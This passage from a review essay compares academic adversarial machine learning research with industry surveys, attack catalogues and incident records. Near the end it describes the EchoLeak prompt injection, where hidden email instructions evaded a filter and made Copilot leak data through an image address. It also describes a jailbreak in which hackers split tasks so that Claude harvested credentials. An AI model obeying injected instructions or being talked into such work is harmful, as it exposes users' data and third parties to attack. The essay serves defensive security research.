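An attacker can also get a backdoor into a company's system by publishing a backdoored model, without touching the company's own data. Nearly half of respondents (48.1%) fine-tune models from third parties, and only about a quarter use no third-party models at all. Most third-party models presumably come from honest suppliers, so the 48.1% measures how many companies depend on someone else's training, not how many have a backdoor. This dependence makes research on inspecting and repairing finished models look more useful than the 4.7% figure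 for data access would suggest.

### How many queries companies allow

According to Grosse and colleagues, research concentrates on medium query budgets, while companies tend to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. Of their respondents, 36.5% allow none, 15.5% allow fewer than 100, and 15.6% set no limit. Only 13.3% chose a limit in between, and 19.1% didn't answer.

This mismatch is smaller than it appears, because an attack that needs 500 queries works just as well on a system that allows a million. The useful figure is the share of systems that allow at least as many queries as the attack needs. The shares below, which come from adding up the survey's categories, are ranges because the survey doesn't show where in a category each limit falls.

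| Queries the attack needs | Evasion papers | Extraction papers | Systems that allow that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 28.9–44.4% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 24.1–28.9% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 16.7–24.1% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 15.6–16.7% |

Most of the evasion papers therefore describe attacks that would be possible on about a quarter of the systems, or more than half of those that accept any queries. Even the most demanding extraction attacks would be possible on about a sixth of the systems. Reducing the number of queries an attack requires from 1,000 to 100 would make it possible on fewer than 5% more of the systems. Going well below 100 could add another 15.5%, which supports Grosse and colleagues' advice to study attacks that use very few queries.

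Both sets of numbers are rough. According to the reviews of evasion and extraction, papers often report more queries than an attack needs. The survey question was how many outputs a third party could query "during the entire time the model is available". Few companies set a lifetime limit, so some respondents may have given a daily limit or guessed. The lowest answer on the printed questionnaire is "<10", with no option for zero, so some of the 36.5% reported as allowing no queries may allow a few. An attacker could also exceed a per-account limit by using several accounts.

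A company that sets no limit can add one fairly easily, so Grosse and colleagues sensibly conclude that a security assessment shouldn't depend on a setting that someone could change at any time. The same applies to changes that widen access, since a company with no outside users this year may open its model to customers next year.

Researchers have rarely studied some common kinds of access. In about 10% of cases, outsiders can see a model's outputs but can't choose its inputs, like someone reading recommendations on a public website. Grosse and colleagues found only one extraction paper that comes close to this situation, and they know of no membership inference work that assumes it. They also recommend more research on transfer attacks where the attacker's data differs from the target's, a gap that Suya and colleagues also found in the evasion literature.

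### The case for and against white-box research

White-box evasion was possible for 4.1% of respondents, whereas the Belfast study found white-box attacks in 60% of papers. The first figure is a share of systems and the second is a share of papers. A paper may also include a white-box attack purely to test a defence, so the gap does not show that researchers are wasting their time.

White-box tests are useful because an attacker with more knowledge can always ignore it. Let $A_b$ be the attacks open to a black-box attacker, $A_w$ those open to a white-box attacker, and $s(a)$ the success rate of attack $a$. Since $A_b$ is contained in $A_w$,

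$$\max_{a \in A_b} s(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A_w} s(a).$$

A defence that holds against the best white-box attack will hold against every black-box attack under the same limits on changing the input. One white-box test can therefore replace many black-box tests, and its result still applies if the model's parameters leak.

In practice, researchers know only the best attack found so far. For example, defences based on gradient masking passed the usual white-box tests but failed once attackers stopped relying on the gradient. Passing a white-box test can therefore give false confidence unless the tester has adapted the attack to the defence.

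The upper bound set by white-box attacks can also be much too high to predict how often a weaker attacker will succeed. Suya and colleagues found that even black-box attacks succeed far less often when the attacker sees only the chosen label and not the scores, so a white-box success rate is a poor guide to the risk from someone who knows even less. A company deciding whether to pay for a defence also needs the success rate for weaker attackers.

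**Open-weight models**, whose parameters anyone can download, strengthen the case for white-box research. A company that runs such a model unchanged faces attackers with white-box access even if it publishes nothing itself. If the company fine-tunes the model, attackers don't have the final parameters, but they can use the original to prepare an attack that may also work on the fine-tuned version. A respondent could therefore truthfully say that outsiders have no access to the company's model and still face an attacker who knows most of what is in it. The survey didn't ask whether the third-party models that respondents fine-tune are public, so it can't show how common this is. Still, the use of open-weight models is a good reason to think that 4.1% underestimates the share of systems that face a well-informed attacker.

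Even when a company keeps its model's parameters secret, attackers can sometimes get similar knowledge by building a copy of the model, as researchers did to evade Proofpoint's email filter.

How often an attack is possible also doesn't determine how much research it deserves. A rare weakness in a widely used product could do more harm than a common one in software that few people use. The 4.1% could include systems where a single mistake would be very expensive, or only hobby projects. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents how much their product's security mattered to them, but didn't connect the answers to the kind of access outsiders have.

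Companies may also restrict access because researchers warned them about these attacks, in which case the low percentages would partly reflect the success of the research. Grosse and colleagues found no significant correlation between respondents' experience with AI security and the access their systems allow, which counts somewhat against this explanation. However, they used a strict threshold of $p < 0.0009$ because they were testing 56 relationships at once, so they could have missed a weaker correlation. An engineer's experience may also have little influence on what access a company sells.

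The best argument against more white-box work is that it takes time from other research. Another white-box attack on an undefended image classifier would probably teach researchers very little, since they already know that these attacks nearly always succeed. Studying attacks that use few queries, data from a different source or no visible outputs would help answer questions about which there is much less evidence. White-box tests remain the right choice for checking a new defence and for studying models that anyone can download.

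### The systems companies run

More than half of the survey's respondents used between 10 and 1,000 features, meaning separate values in each input. Grosse and colleagues note that this is similar to some popular research datasets, including the handwritten digits of MNIST, which have 784 pixels each. But even if a bank's customer record also had 784 values, an attacker couldn't change a date of birth or an account balance as freely as the brightness of a pixel.

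Many attackers would also need to know the subject. About 38% of respondents work with a domain expert, such as a doctor on a healthcare project, and an attacker might need similar expertise to make a false record look plausible. This difficulty rarely arises in papers on image classifiers.

The need for speed also limits which defences are practical. About 36% of respondents need answers in real time, and only 11% said that time didn't matter. Randomised smoothing, a defence that may run a model thousands of times on each input, would be too slow for many of these systems.

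Most companies that use AI now don't build it, and they are the survey's largest omission. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that 85% of businesses using AI used it to process or generate text, 7% used agents, and few developed AI themselves. Technopolis, the consultancy that carried out the research with the polling firm IFF Research, reports that they surveyed 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025 and that 16% of those businesses used AI.

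In June 2026, 18% of businesses with at least ten employees used large language models, 12% used machine learning to process data, and only 6% used it to process images, according to the ONS, the UK's national statistics office. By contrast, most academic papers on AI security in the Belfast study dealt only with image recognition. The ONS percentages don't measure how much is at stake, since one maker of self-driving cars may matter more than a thousand offices that sort photographs. Still, they make it hard to justify research on images by saying that companies typically use AI to process them.

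Many of the survey's questions have obvious answers for a company that rents access to a language model, because it doesn't hold the parameters and usually can't see the training data. It is more useful to ask who can put text where the model will read it, and what the model can do next. For example, anyone who knows an employee's address can indirectly query an email assistant by sending a message. The assistant may have no public interface, so its owner could easily overlook this and say that outsiders can't query the model. *LLM in the Middle* accounts for such differences by giving each threat a severity score and listing the kinds of deployment it applies to.

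Recent surveys do cover how companies using language models handle security. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), with fieldwork from August to December 2025, found that 31% of UK businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices to manage its risks. This figure may exaggerate the problem, because a business that is only considering AI has less reason to have such practices. The UK government's older *AI Cyber Security Survey Report* counted current users separately and found that 47% had no security practices specifically for AI, and another 13% were unsure. According to Stedman of IFF Research, that survey interviewed 350 businesses in seven sectors, chosen because they were likely to use AI or were part of critical infrastructure, so the two results can't show a trend.

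The older survey also found that 38% to 60% of businesses, depending on the technology, had bought their AI ready-made, and 21% had developed machine learning in-house.

### What practitioners fear and report

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed a developer and someone responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. They asked which attack would affect each organisation most. Ten organisations chose poisoning, 6 model stealing, 4 model inversion, 4 backdoors and 3 membership inference. Only 2 chose adversarial examples, and none chose adversarial examples in the physical world. These counts add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could choose only one attack, so there must be a small error.

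Around the same time, nearly half the papers in He and colleagues' 2019 corpus were about evasion. The contrast is better evidence of what companies feared than of the risks they faced, because only 5 of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the organisations worried about poisoning because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post abuse, and worried less about physical attacks because none of them made cars or drones.

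Most organisations thought ordinary attacks were more urgent. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats, and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Only six organisations, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Elsewhere the paper gives this as 25 of 28, which contradicts its statement that three organisations had not answered satisfactorily. Many security analysts also assumed that popular machine learning software already protected them against attacks on machine learning.

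Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people and again found that poisoning caused the most concern. Before naming any attacks, they asked an open question about security challenges. Attacks on machine learning came up 21 times, ordinary security problems 35 times, and problems with data 52 times, though many answers about data were too vague to interpret. Seven answers named poisoning, three named evasion, and one named model stealing.

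They then described several attacks and asked people why each was or wasn't relevant. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning and evasion was that an attacker couldn't get at the data. Others said the attack made no sense for their product, or that nobody would bother. Three people dismissed model stealing because their model didn't stay in use long enough to be worth copying. Those who did worry about stealing usually feared losing intellectual property, while membership inference mainly raised fears of a data breach.

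Grosse and colleagues included an invented threat, a pattern in the training data that would delete the model, to check whether respondents were agreeing that everything was dangerous. Respondents rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks, although some were still very concerned about it. People who knew about adversarial machine learning worried more about the real attacks. Ignorance may make others complacent, or people who are already worried may learn about the subject.

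Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025) suggests that concerns have changed since companies adopted language models. The share of organisations naming privacy as their top concern fell from 73% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, while misuse by attackers and risks from agents became more prominent. Lakera sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in this result. A change in who answered the survey could also explain part of the fall.

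The 2022 survey is more informative about actual attacks. Twenty-four of the 139 respondents said that someone or something had got round their AI system at least once. When asked for details, only five described an attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four described other security problems such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

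Three of the five cases were evasion. One involved job seekers who sent spam to improve their chances with a recruitment system. The other two involved self-driving cars that misread images and planned dangerous routes, but the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors deliberately. The remaining two cases were poisoning. The description of one was vague. In the other, workers who labelled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work.

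Between 2% and 4% of respondents reported an attack on machine learning, depending on whether the two car cases count. The true share could be higher, because people may not notice an attack or may not want to report one, and 35 respondents were academics with no industry experience. It could be lower among companies in general, since people who have experienced an attack may be more willing to answer a security questionnaire. The labelling case is the clearest example of poisoning in either survey, and it required neither knowledge of the model nor access by outsiders. In the later survey's terms, those workers had controlled access, so a company like theirs could have reported that its training data was closed to third parties.

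## What attacks on deployed systems show

Records of real attacks are more direct evidence of what attackers do than surveys, which depend on what practitioners remember and are willing to tell. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) compare cases from industry with every relevant paper from the four leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021. They conclude that real attackers mostly use simpler methods than the gradient calculations behind many attacks in research papers. Four of the six researchers worked for companies, including Meta and Norton, so they had access to systems that academics rarely see.

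### Spam, phishing and a contest

Papers on evading spam filters usually assume a single classifier that reads a message, blocks or allows it, and lets the sender see the verdict. Facebook's system has four layers:

- The automation layer looks for scripts and bots, and stops anyone who queries the system rapidly to learn how it behaves.
- The access layer checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
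- The activity layer looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting much faster than ordinary users do.
- The application layer examines the content itself. This is where Facebook uses the deep learning models that papers typically attack.

Spam has to pass all four. If $q_i$ is the chance that it passes layer $i$ after passing the earlier ones, its overall chance is

$$q_1\,q_2\,q_3\,q_4.$$

Suppose each is 20%. Then 0.16% of spam gets through. An adversarial example that always fools the content classifier raises this to 0.8%, which is five times as much but still very little. (These numbers are invented. Apruzzese and colleagues don't say how much spam each layer stops.)

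Spammers also learn little from failure, because they can't tell which layer caught them and Facebook's response varies. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, show a puzzle or wait to see what happens next, and it can respond differently to the same post at different times.

A patient spammer who imitates a normal user could pass the activity layer. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this but expect such attacks to be rare, because one spam post earns almost nothing and a spammer has to send a great many. This is a good argument about spam, but it is much weaker for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, such as one targeting a bank's payment system.

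To look for adversarial examples in real use, researchers examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to spot web pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022, its results were uncertain for 9,174 pages aimed at the 40 most commonly imitated sites. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The other 4,500 were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a brand had a new logo.

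None of the 100 pages clearly required computing a gradient. The most common trick, used on 25 pages, was to change the style of the company's name. The logo was blurred on 23 pages and cropped on 20, and 16 pages left out the company's name. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used methods like these for decades to stop software from reading the text on a page.

This evidence is useful because it comes from one company's logs and not from incidents that somebody chose to report. But the sample has a serious weakness, because it contains only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. The detector would confidently classify a fully successful adversarial example as safe, so the analysts would never have seen it. The study therefore shows that simple tricks are common among partly successful attacks, but provides less evidence about attacks that succeeded completely.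 Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation, that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page whether its maker used a gradient or a lucky guess.

They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. Under the rules, these teams were ranked by how few queries they had used.

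| Place | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people; finished on day 42, the last day |
| 2nd | 343 | Finished on day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | One person; finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

Researchers often use the number of queries as a measure of what an attack costs. Here it is misleading. Let $q$ be the number of queries, $c$ the price of each, $h$ the hours of skilled work and $w$ the hourly wage, so that the total cost is

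$$C = cq + wh.$$

At a cent per query, the fourth team's queries would have cost about $100 and the winners' about $3. One extra day of skilled work would cost more than the difference. A criminal would probably prefer the fourth team's method unless the target limited queries. The winners had themselves considered an attack that used many queries before they saw how few their rivals were using.

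In a malware contest the year before, the winning defenders stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. But the winning attackers got past every detector by embedding each malicious program inside another program.

### What the security conferences published

To review the literature, Apruzzese and colleagues went through the 1,549 papers accepted by the four conferences. They picked out 131 candidates and kept 88 that attacked or defended machine learning, with two people reading each. They excluded papers on federated learning and broad overviews. The counts by attack below come from adding up their table of papers.

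| Main attack | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 13 | 13 | 20 | 46 (52%) |
| Poisoning, including backdoors | 4 | 3 | 11 | 18 (20%) |
| Membership inference | 4 | 5 | 7 | 16 (18%) |
| Model extraction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 (9%) |

He and colleagues had put evasion at about 47% in 2019, so two corpora now agree that it made up roughly half of the research before the field shifted to language models. Both draw heavily on leading conferences, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from unrelated samples. Research on poisoning grew fastest, and Apruzzese and colleagues suspect that researchers were responding to the Microsoft interviews in which companies named poisoning as their main worry. If so, practitioners' fears affect what academics study, although 11 papers in one year are little evidence of a trend.

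Apruzzese and colleagues count 24 defence papers, which leaves 64 attack papers, or 2.7 for every defence paper. Zhang found a ratio of 2.1 among papers from security venues. Some of Apruzzese and colleagues' labels are debatable. Six of the papers they count as attacks mainly propose a tool, such as a phishing detector, and then test whether it can be fooled. They also count *Hermes Attack*, which is about stealing models, as a defence paper.

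Here too, most papers (63%) use images, but the share fell from over 75% in 2019 to 50% in 2021 as work on speech, graphs and games increased. Apruzzese and colleagues say that only 5% of papers consider malware, phishing or intrusion detection, but their own table lists five papers on malware, two on phishing and five on network traffic, or about 14% in all. Even 14% is a small share for computer security conferences.

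They give no percentage for white-box attacks because they decided that the scenarios differed too much to be counted together. For each paper, they recorded the weakest attacker, reasoning that attacks needing less knowledge are closer to reality. Their examples support the decision not to give a percentage. One paper's "gray-box" attacker knows everything about the model except its training data, which is how another paper defines "white-box". One paper describes an attacker as having both "no access" and "API access" to a model in the same sentence. The Belfast team's figure of 60% white-box must depend on many judgements about how to classify such attackers.

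Sixteen of the 88 papers used a system or model that people use in practice. Nine used closed commercial products, six used open systems or models, and one used both kinds. The criterion for inclusion was generous, since it allowed popular image models with known practical uses. No paper attacked a system whose verdicts ordinary users can't observe directly, such as Facebook's. Nearly 80% of the papers tested a model on its own, without the software that prepares its inputs or acts on its outputs.

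A few papers describe attacks that this leaves out. In one, the attacker hides a picture inside a larger image so that it appears only when software shrinks the image for the model. The attack works even though the model correctly labels the picture it receives. In another, researchers projected a phantom figure of a person onto a road, and real cars stopped, as their designers intended them to do when a person seems to be in the way.

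### How far the claim about simple attacks holds

Apruzzese and colleagues claim that attackers choose the easiest method that works, and that they attack a whole system, of which the model is only one part. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) supports both claims. It describes how a team at Microsoft, with full knowledge of the code and the models, attacked deployed products with millions of users. Unsophisticated attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop. The flaws often lay in the program logic that combined several models. For example, if one model failed to reject an invalid image, the next would process it and behave unpredictably.

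Evtimov and colleagues also found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every parameter of the model. Defenders can therefore set a system to stop answering someone who submits several suspicious inputs in a row. A white-box attack that works in a paper after thousands of unmonitored attempts may fail against a product that monitors for them.

Simple attacks may be common only because systems are still weak. If every phishing detector could cope with blurred logos, phishers would have a reason to learn harder techniques. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can rule out more capable attackers in future. Their evidence bears on what a company should fix first, and doesn't show that research on stronger attacks is wasted.

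Simple tactics can now reach the model itself, and not just the software around it, because anyone can attack a language model by writing to it in plain English. AI agents have also changed what attacks cost since 2022. The main expense in the phishing contest was skilled human time, and agents can now do some of that work cheaply. Attacks that took too much labor to be worthwhile for criminals in 2022 may be worthwhile today.

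### Catalogues of attacks

The best-known collection of cases is ATLAS, run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems and illustrates them with case studies. The number of case studies has grown quickly. Trend Micro, a security company, counted 31 accepted since 2020 when it announced one of its own. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 33 in September 2025, and EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a more recent guide from a training company, gives 68.

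Much of this apparent doubling of attacks within about a year reflects changes in how the catalogue is run and more people looking for cases. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit a project with 16 companies for more than 20 new case studies. The project also made it easier for outsiders to submit cases, and ATLAS moved to monthly releases.

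Many of the cases are not crimes. Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), the MITRE group that ran the project, describes an earlier batch as based on "real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises". EC-Council calls all 68 cases "real-world", which obscures the difference between attacks and exercises. Since September 2025, ATLAS has also rated the evidence for each technique, starting with "feasible" for those shown to work in research. This helps defenders prioritize. But each rating applies to a technique rather than a case, so one real crime and 20 demonstrations could all appear under the same rating.

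Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, list the 26 case studies that ATLAS held when they collected their data, covering 2016 to 2024. The cases divide roughly as follows by subject and by who was responsible.

| Kind of case | Cases | With a criminal or hostile user behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 9 | 2 |
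| Poisoning and backdoors | 5 | 2 |
| Flaws in ordinary software or its suppliers | 5 | 2 |
| Prompt injection | 4 | 0 |
| Copying a model | 2 | 0 |
| Disrupting a service | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 6 |

The row counts are approximate because some cases fit more than one row, but the totals are more reliable. Researchers, red teams and curious individuals account for about 20 of the 26 cases. These include the Proofpoint evasion and a case in which a team at Palo Alto Networks got past a detector for botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The rest include cases in which users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay and someone planted malicious code in a component of PyTorch, a popular machine learning library.

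The mix of attacks in the ATLAS cases is somewhat like the mix in the conference papers, with evasion most common and poisoning second. This similarity doesn't confirm that academics study the right things, because researchers also produced most of the ATLAS cases. The differences are more informative. Ordinary software flaws make up nearly a fifth of the cases but barely appear in the papers, while membership inference makes up 18% of the papers and none of the cases.

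### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of press and other reports about harm from AI, most of which involves no attacker. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it for "evasion" and found two reports, then for "adversarial machine learning" and found six. Foundjem and colleagues later searched it for terms such as "attack" and got 254 results. The database had grown in between, but the search terms probably explain most of the difference. A journalist reporting that a man fooled a face scanner has no reason to use the phrase "adversarial machine learning", while a search for "attack" also returns reports of other kinds of attack, such as drone strikes.

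Foundjem and colleagues used 12 cases from the database, and their titles show how loosely such a search fits AI security:

- Four are about AI or automation as a weapon or tool. They cover two political disinformation operations, a military drone, and a bank fraud in which criminals cloned a company director's voice.
- One is the theft of $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund that ran on a blockchain. It exploited a flaw in the fund's code, not in an AI system.
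- Four describe research or explain a technique. Two of these appear to report the same experiment, in which a Chinese laboratory used stickers on a road to misdirect a Tesla.
- Poachers got past a South African wildlife park's high-tech security and killed four rhinos.
- Twitter users hijacked a bot built on the language model GPT-3, and somebody got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions. Both used prompt injection.

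At most three of the 12 are therefore attacks on a working AI system by someone other than a researcher: the poachers, the Twitter users and perhaps the person who questioned Bing Chat. None of the three attacks required much knowledge of machine learning.

The full study covers 93 attack scenarios, which Foundjem and colleagues describe at one point as real-world. Of these, 55 come from academic literature, 26 from ATLAS and 12 from the incident database. The six hostile cases from ATLAS and the three from the database make up about a tenth of the total. Most of the rest are attacks that researchers have shown to be possible. A count of scenarios by attack type would therefore mainly measure research attention and couldn't show whether that attention matches risk.

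### Software vulnerability records

Flaws in ordinary software are much better documented. Anyone who finds one can have it listed in a public register, where it receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number and usually a severity score. Foundjem and colleagues collected the CVE numbers mentioned in discussions of more than 800 popular machine learning projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

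The most common problems were denial of service, where an attacker can make a program crash or hang; failure to check inputs properly; and buffer overflows, where a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. Programmers have dealt with all three for decades. The projects with the most flaws included TensorFlow, which is used to build models; OpenCV, an image library; and NumPy, which handles arrays of numbers. Many of the flaws came from other software that these projects depend on, such as the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the text editor Vim.

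A company that runs its own models has good reason to keep such software up to date, but the counts are weak evidence of how often anyone attacks AI systems. A flaw can have a CVE number without any criminal having used it, and popular projects accumulate more CVEs partly because more people examine the code. A flaw in Vim may affect a programmer's laptop but not the model the programmer is building. The US government keeps a separate catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which is closer to a measure of risk.

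The register also suits software better than it suits models. A buffer overflow is in a particular version of a program and can be patched, but a classifier's weakness to adversarial examples is spread over all its parameters, and no patch removes it completely. Nobody assigns a CVE number to each adversarial image. Comparing CVE counts with counts of evasion papers would therefore make ordinary software flaws look more important than they are relative to weaknesses in models.

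### Three incidents from 2025 and 2026

**EchoLeak** was a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's email and documents. Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions, worded as if for a human reader so that Microsoft's filter would not recognise them. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it retrieved the email together with confidential material. The instructions made Copilot put that material into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the material to the attacker, without the employee having to click on anything.

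This attack closely resembles the example of the email assistant that forwards a confidential thread. It worked because the model followed a stranger's instructions and the software around it automatically loaded an outside address. Blocking either one would have stopped the leak. The attack is the best-documented injection of its kind in a major office product, but it was a researcher's demonstration and has no known victims. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which has a CVE number, and said that no customers had been affected.

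According to SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025), Anthropic began to suspect in September 2025 that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state were using its model Claude in an espionage campaign against around 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude collected user names and passwords from their databases, and at its peak made thousands of requests, often several per second. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and notified those affected.

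Most of this operation was AI used for hacking, which is a separate subject from AI security. The jailbreak of Claude does belong to AI security. The hackers split the operation into small tasks and persuaded Claude that it was doing nothing wrong. This is about as simple as an attack on a model can be, although a government backed the attackers. It supports the claim that even capable attackers use the easiest method available.

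The campaign also shows why "attacks on AI systems" are hard to count. The jailbreak was an attack on Anthropic's model, but the harm fell on other organisations, some of which may not have used AI at all. A survey of those organisations about attacks on their AI systems would miss it.

Anthropic pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that people at Cathedral, a start-up that does hacking work for the US government, tried to get in for a few days and failed. They then gave the task to AI agents, which found a way in within 12 hours by exploiting flaws in ordinary business software made by another company. This gave Cathedral access to meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages.

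Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems and obtained contact and account details for some customers and partners. It said its source code and model weights were safe, its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it had cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all of its actions.

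Under NIST's definition, this attack is traditional cybersecurity rather than adversarial machine learning, since it did not fool, poison or copy a model. A mapping study of adversarial machine learning would therefore rightly exclude any paper about it. But a thief could in principle use a similar route to steal a company's model weights, and would then have a perfect copy of the model without ever querying it. Defenses against only the attacks in the extraction literature would give the company no protection from this.

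The incident is also the clearest sign of how the economics of attacks have changed. The flaws were familiar, but the agents saved human time, which had been the expensive part of the phishing contest. One case can't show how general this is, especially since most of the account of the speed comes from a company that sells such services.

| Incident | Who attacked | What failed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
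| EchoLeak | Researchers | The model's judgement, and software that loaded images automatically | None reported |
| Claude espionage campaign | Hackers whom Anthropic links to the Chinese state | Claude's training to refuse | A small number of organisations broken into |
| Intrusion into Anthropic | A start-up testing for flaws | Another company's business software | Some customer and employee data exposed |

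### Why incident counts mislead

An attack enters a database only if somebody notices it, reports it and recognises that it concerns AI. Let $n_i$ be the number of attacks of type $i$ that really happen and $p_i$ the chance that one of them ends up on record. The share of records that concern type $i$ is then

$$\frac{n_i\,p_i}{\sum_j n_j\,p_j},$$

which equals the true share only if $p$ is the same for every type. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts to copy models, of which victims notice 2% and report a tenth of those. That gives two records. Suppose there are also 50 prompt injections, of which people notice 80% and report half. That gives 20. The database would show ten injections for every theft when in reality there were 20 thefts for every injection.

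The chance of noticing varies a great deal between attacks:

- **Model extraction** consists of queries, which can look like a customer's. The copy runs on the thief's own computers.
- **Inference attacks** change nothing in the target system, and the people whose records they expose never find out.
- **Poisoning** may show up only as a model that is slightly less accurate than expected, which also happens for many innocent reasons.
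- **Evasion** succeeds when no alarm goes off. The victim of a phishing page may discover the theft but will seldom know that a classifier had examined the page.
- **Jailbreaks** are often visible to everyone, because people post the results for fun.

Even when something looks wrong, it can be hard to tell whether anyone caused it deliberately. Evtimov and colleagues point out that strange inputs to a model may be an attack or just something new. The respondents in the earlier industry survey who reported misled self-driving cars had this difficulty.

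The absence of membership inference from the ATLAS cases is therefore of little use in judging how often it happens. The experiments on language models are a better reason to doubt that it is a major threat to those models, because the attacks did little better than guessing when the texts were fairly chosen.

Companies that do detect an attack have reasons to keep quiet. One is bad publicity. TechRadar, for example, linked the Anthropic intrusion to the company's coming stock market flotation and called the leak a bad signal. Another is that companies are often bound by confidentiality agreements about the systems they run. MITRE opened a website in 2024 where organisations can report AI incidents, but because reporting is voluntary, most reports will come from those with the staff and inclination to take part.

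Security companies and academics gain from publicising what they find, while a bank that has lost data gains nothing from disclosing it, so demonstrations are bound to be overrepresented. Trend Micro's ATLAS case study, about a supply-chain attack on the process for building an AI model, may well be useful to defenders. The company announced it as "rare and highly impactful" on a page that also promotes its security product. SFist wrote that even Anthropic's announcement of the espionage campaign had a little bragging in it.

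Repetition also distorts the counts. One striking demonstration can lead to a paper, several news stories, an ATLAS case and a CVE number, so a study that combines sources may count it more than once.

Better counts would have to start from the inputs a system receives rather than from what people report. The phishing study did this for one detector over one month, so its evidence on attackers' methods is stronger than a larger incident database's, even though it missed some pages. A company could improve on it by also checking a random sample of the inputs that its model accepted with confidence. If reviewers examine $m$ such inputs and find $k$ attacks, $k/m$ estimates the share of these accepted inputs that are attacks. If they find none, the true share is probably below $3/m$ (the usual 95% limit), so 3,000 clean inputs would suggest a rate under one in a thousand. The method works only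 for attacks that a person can recognise on sight, and could not be used to count theft or inference attacks.
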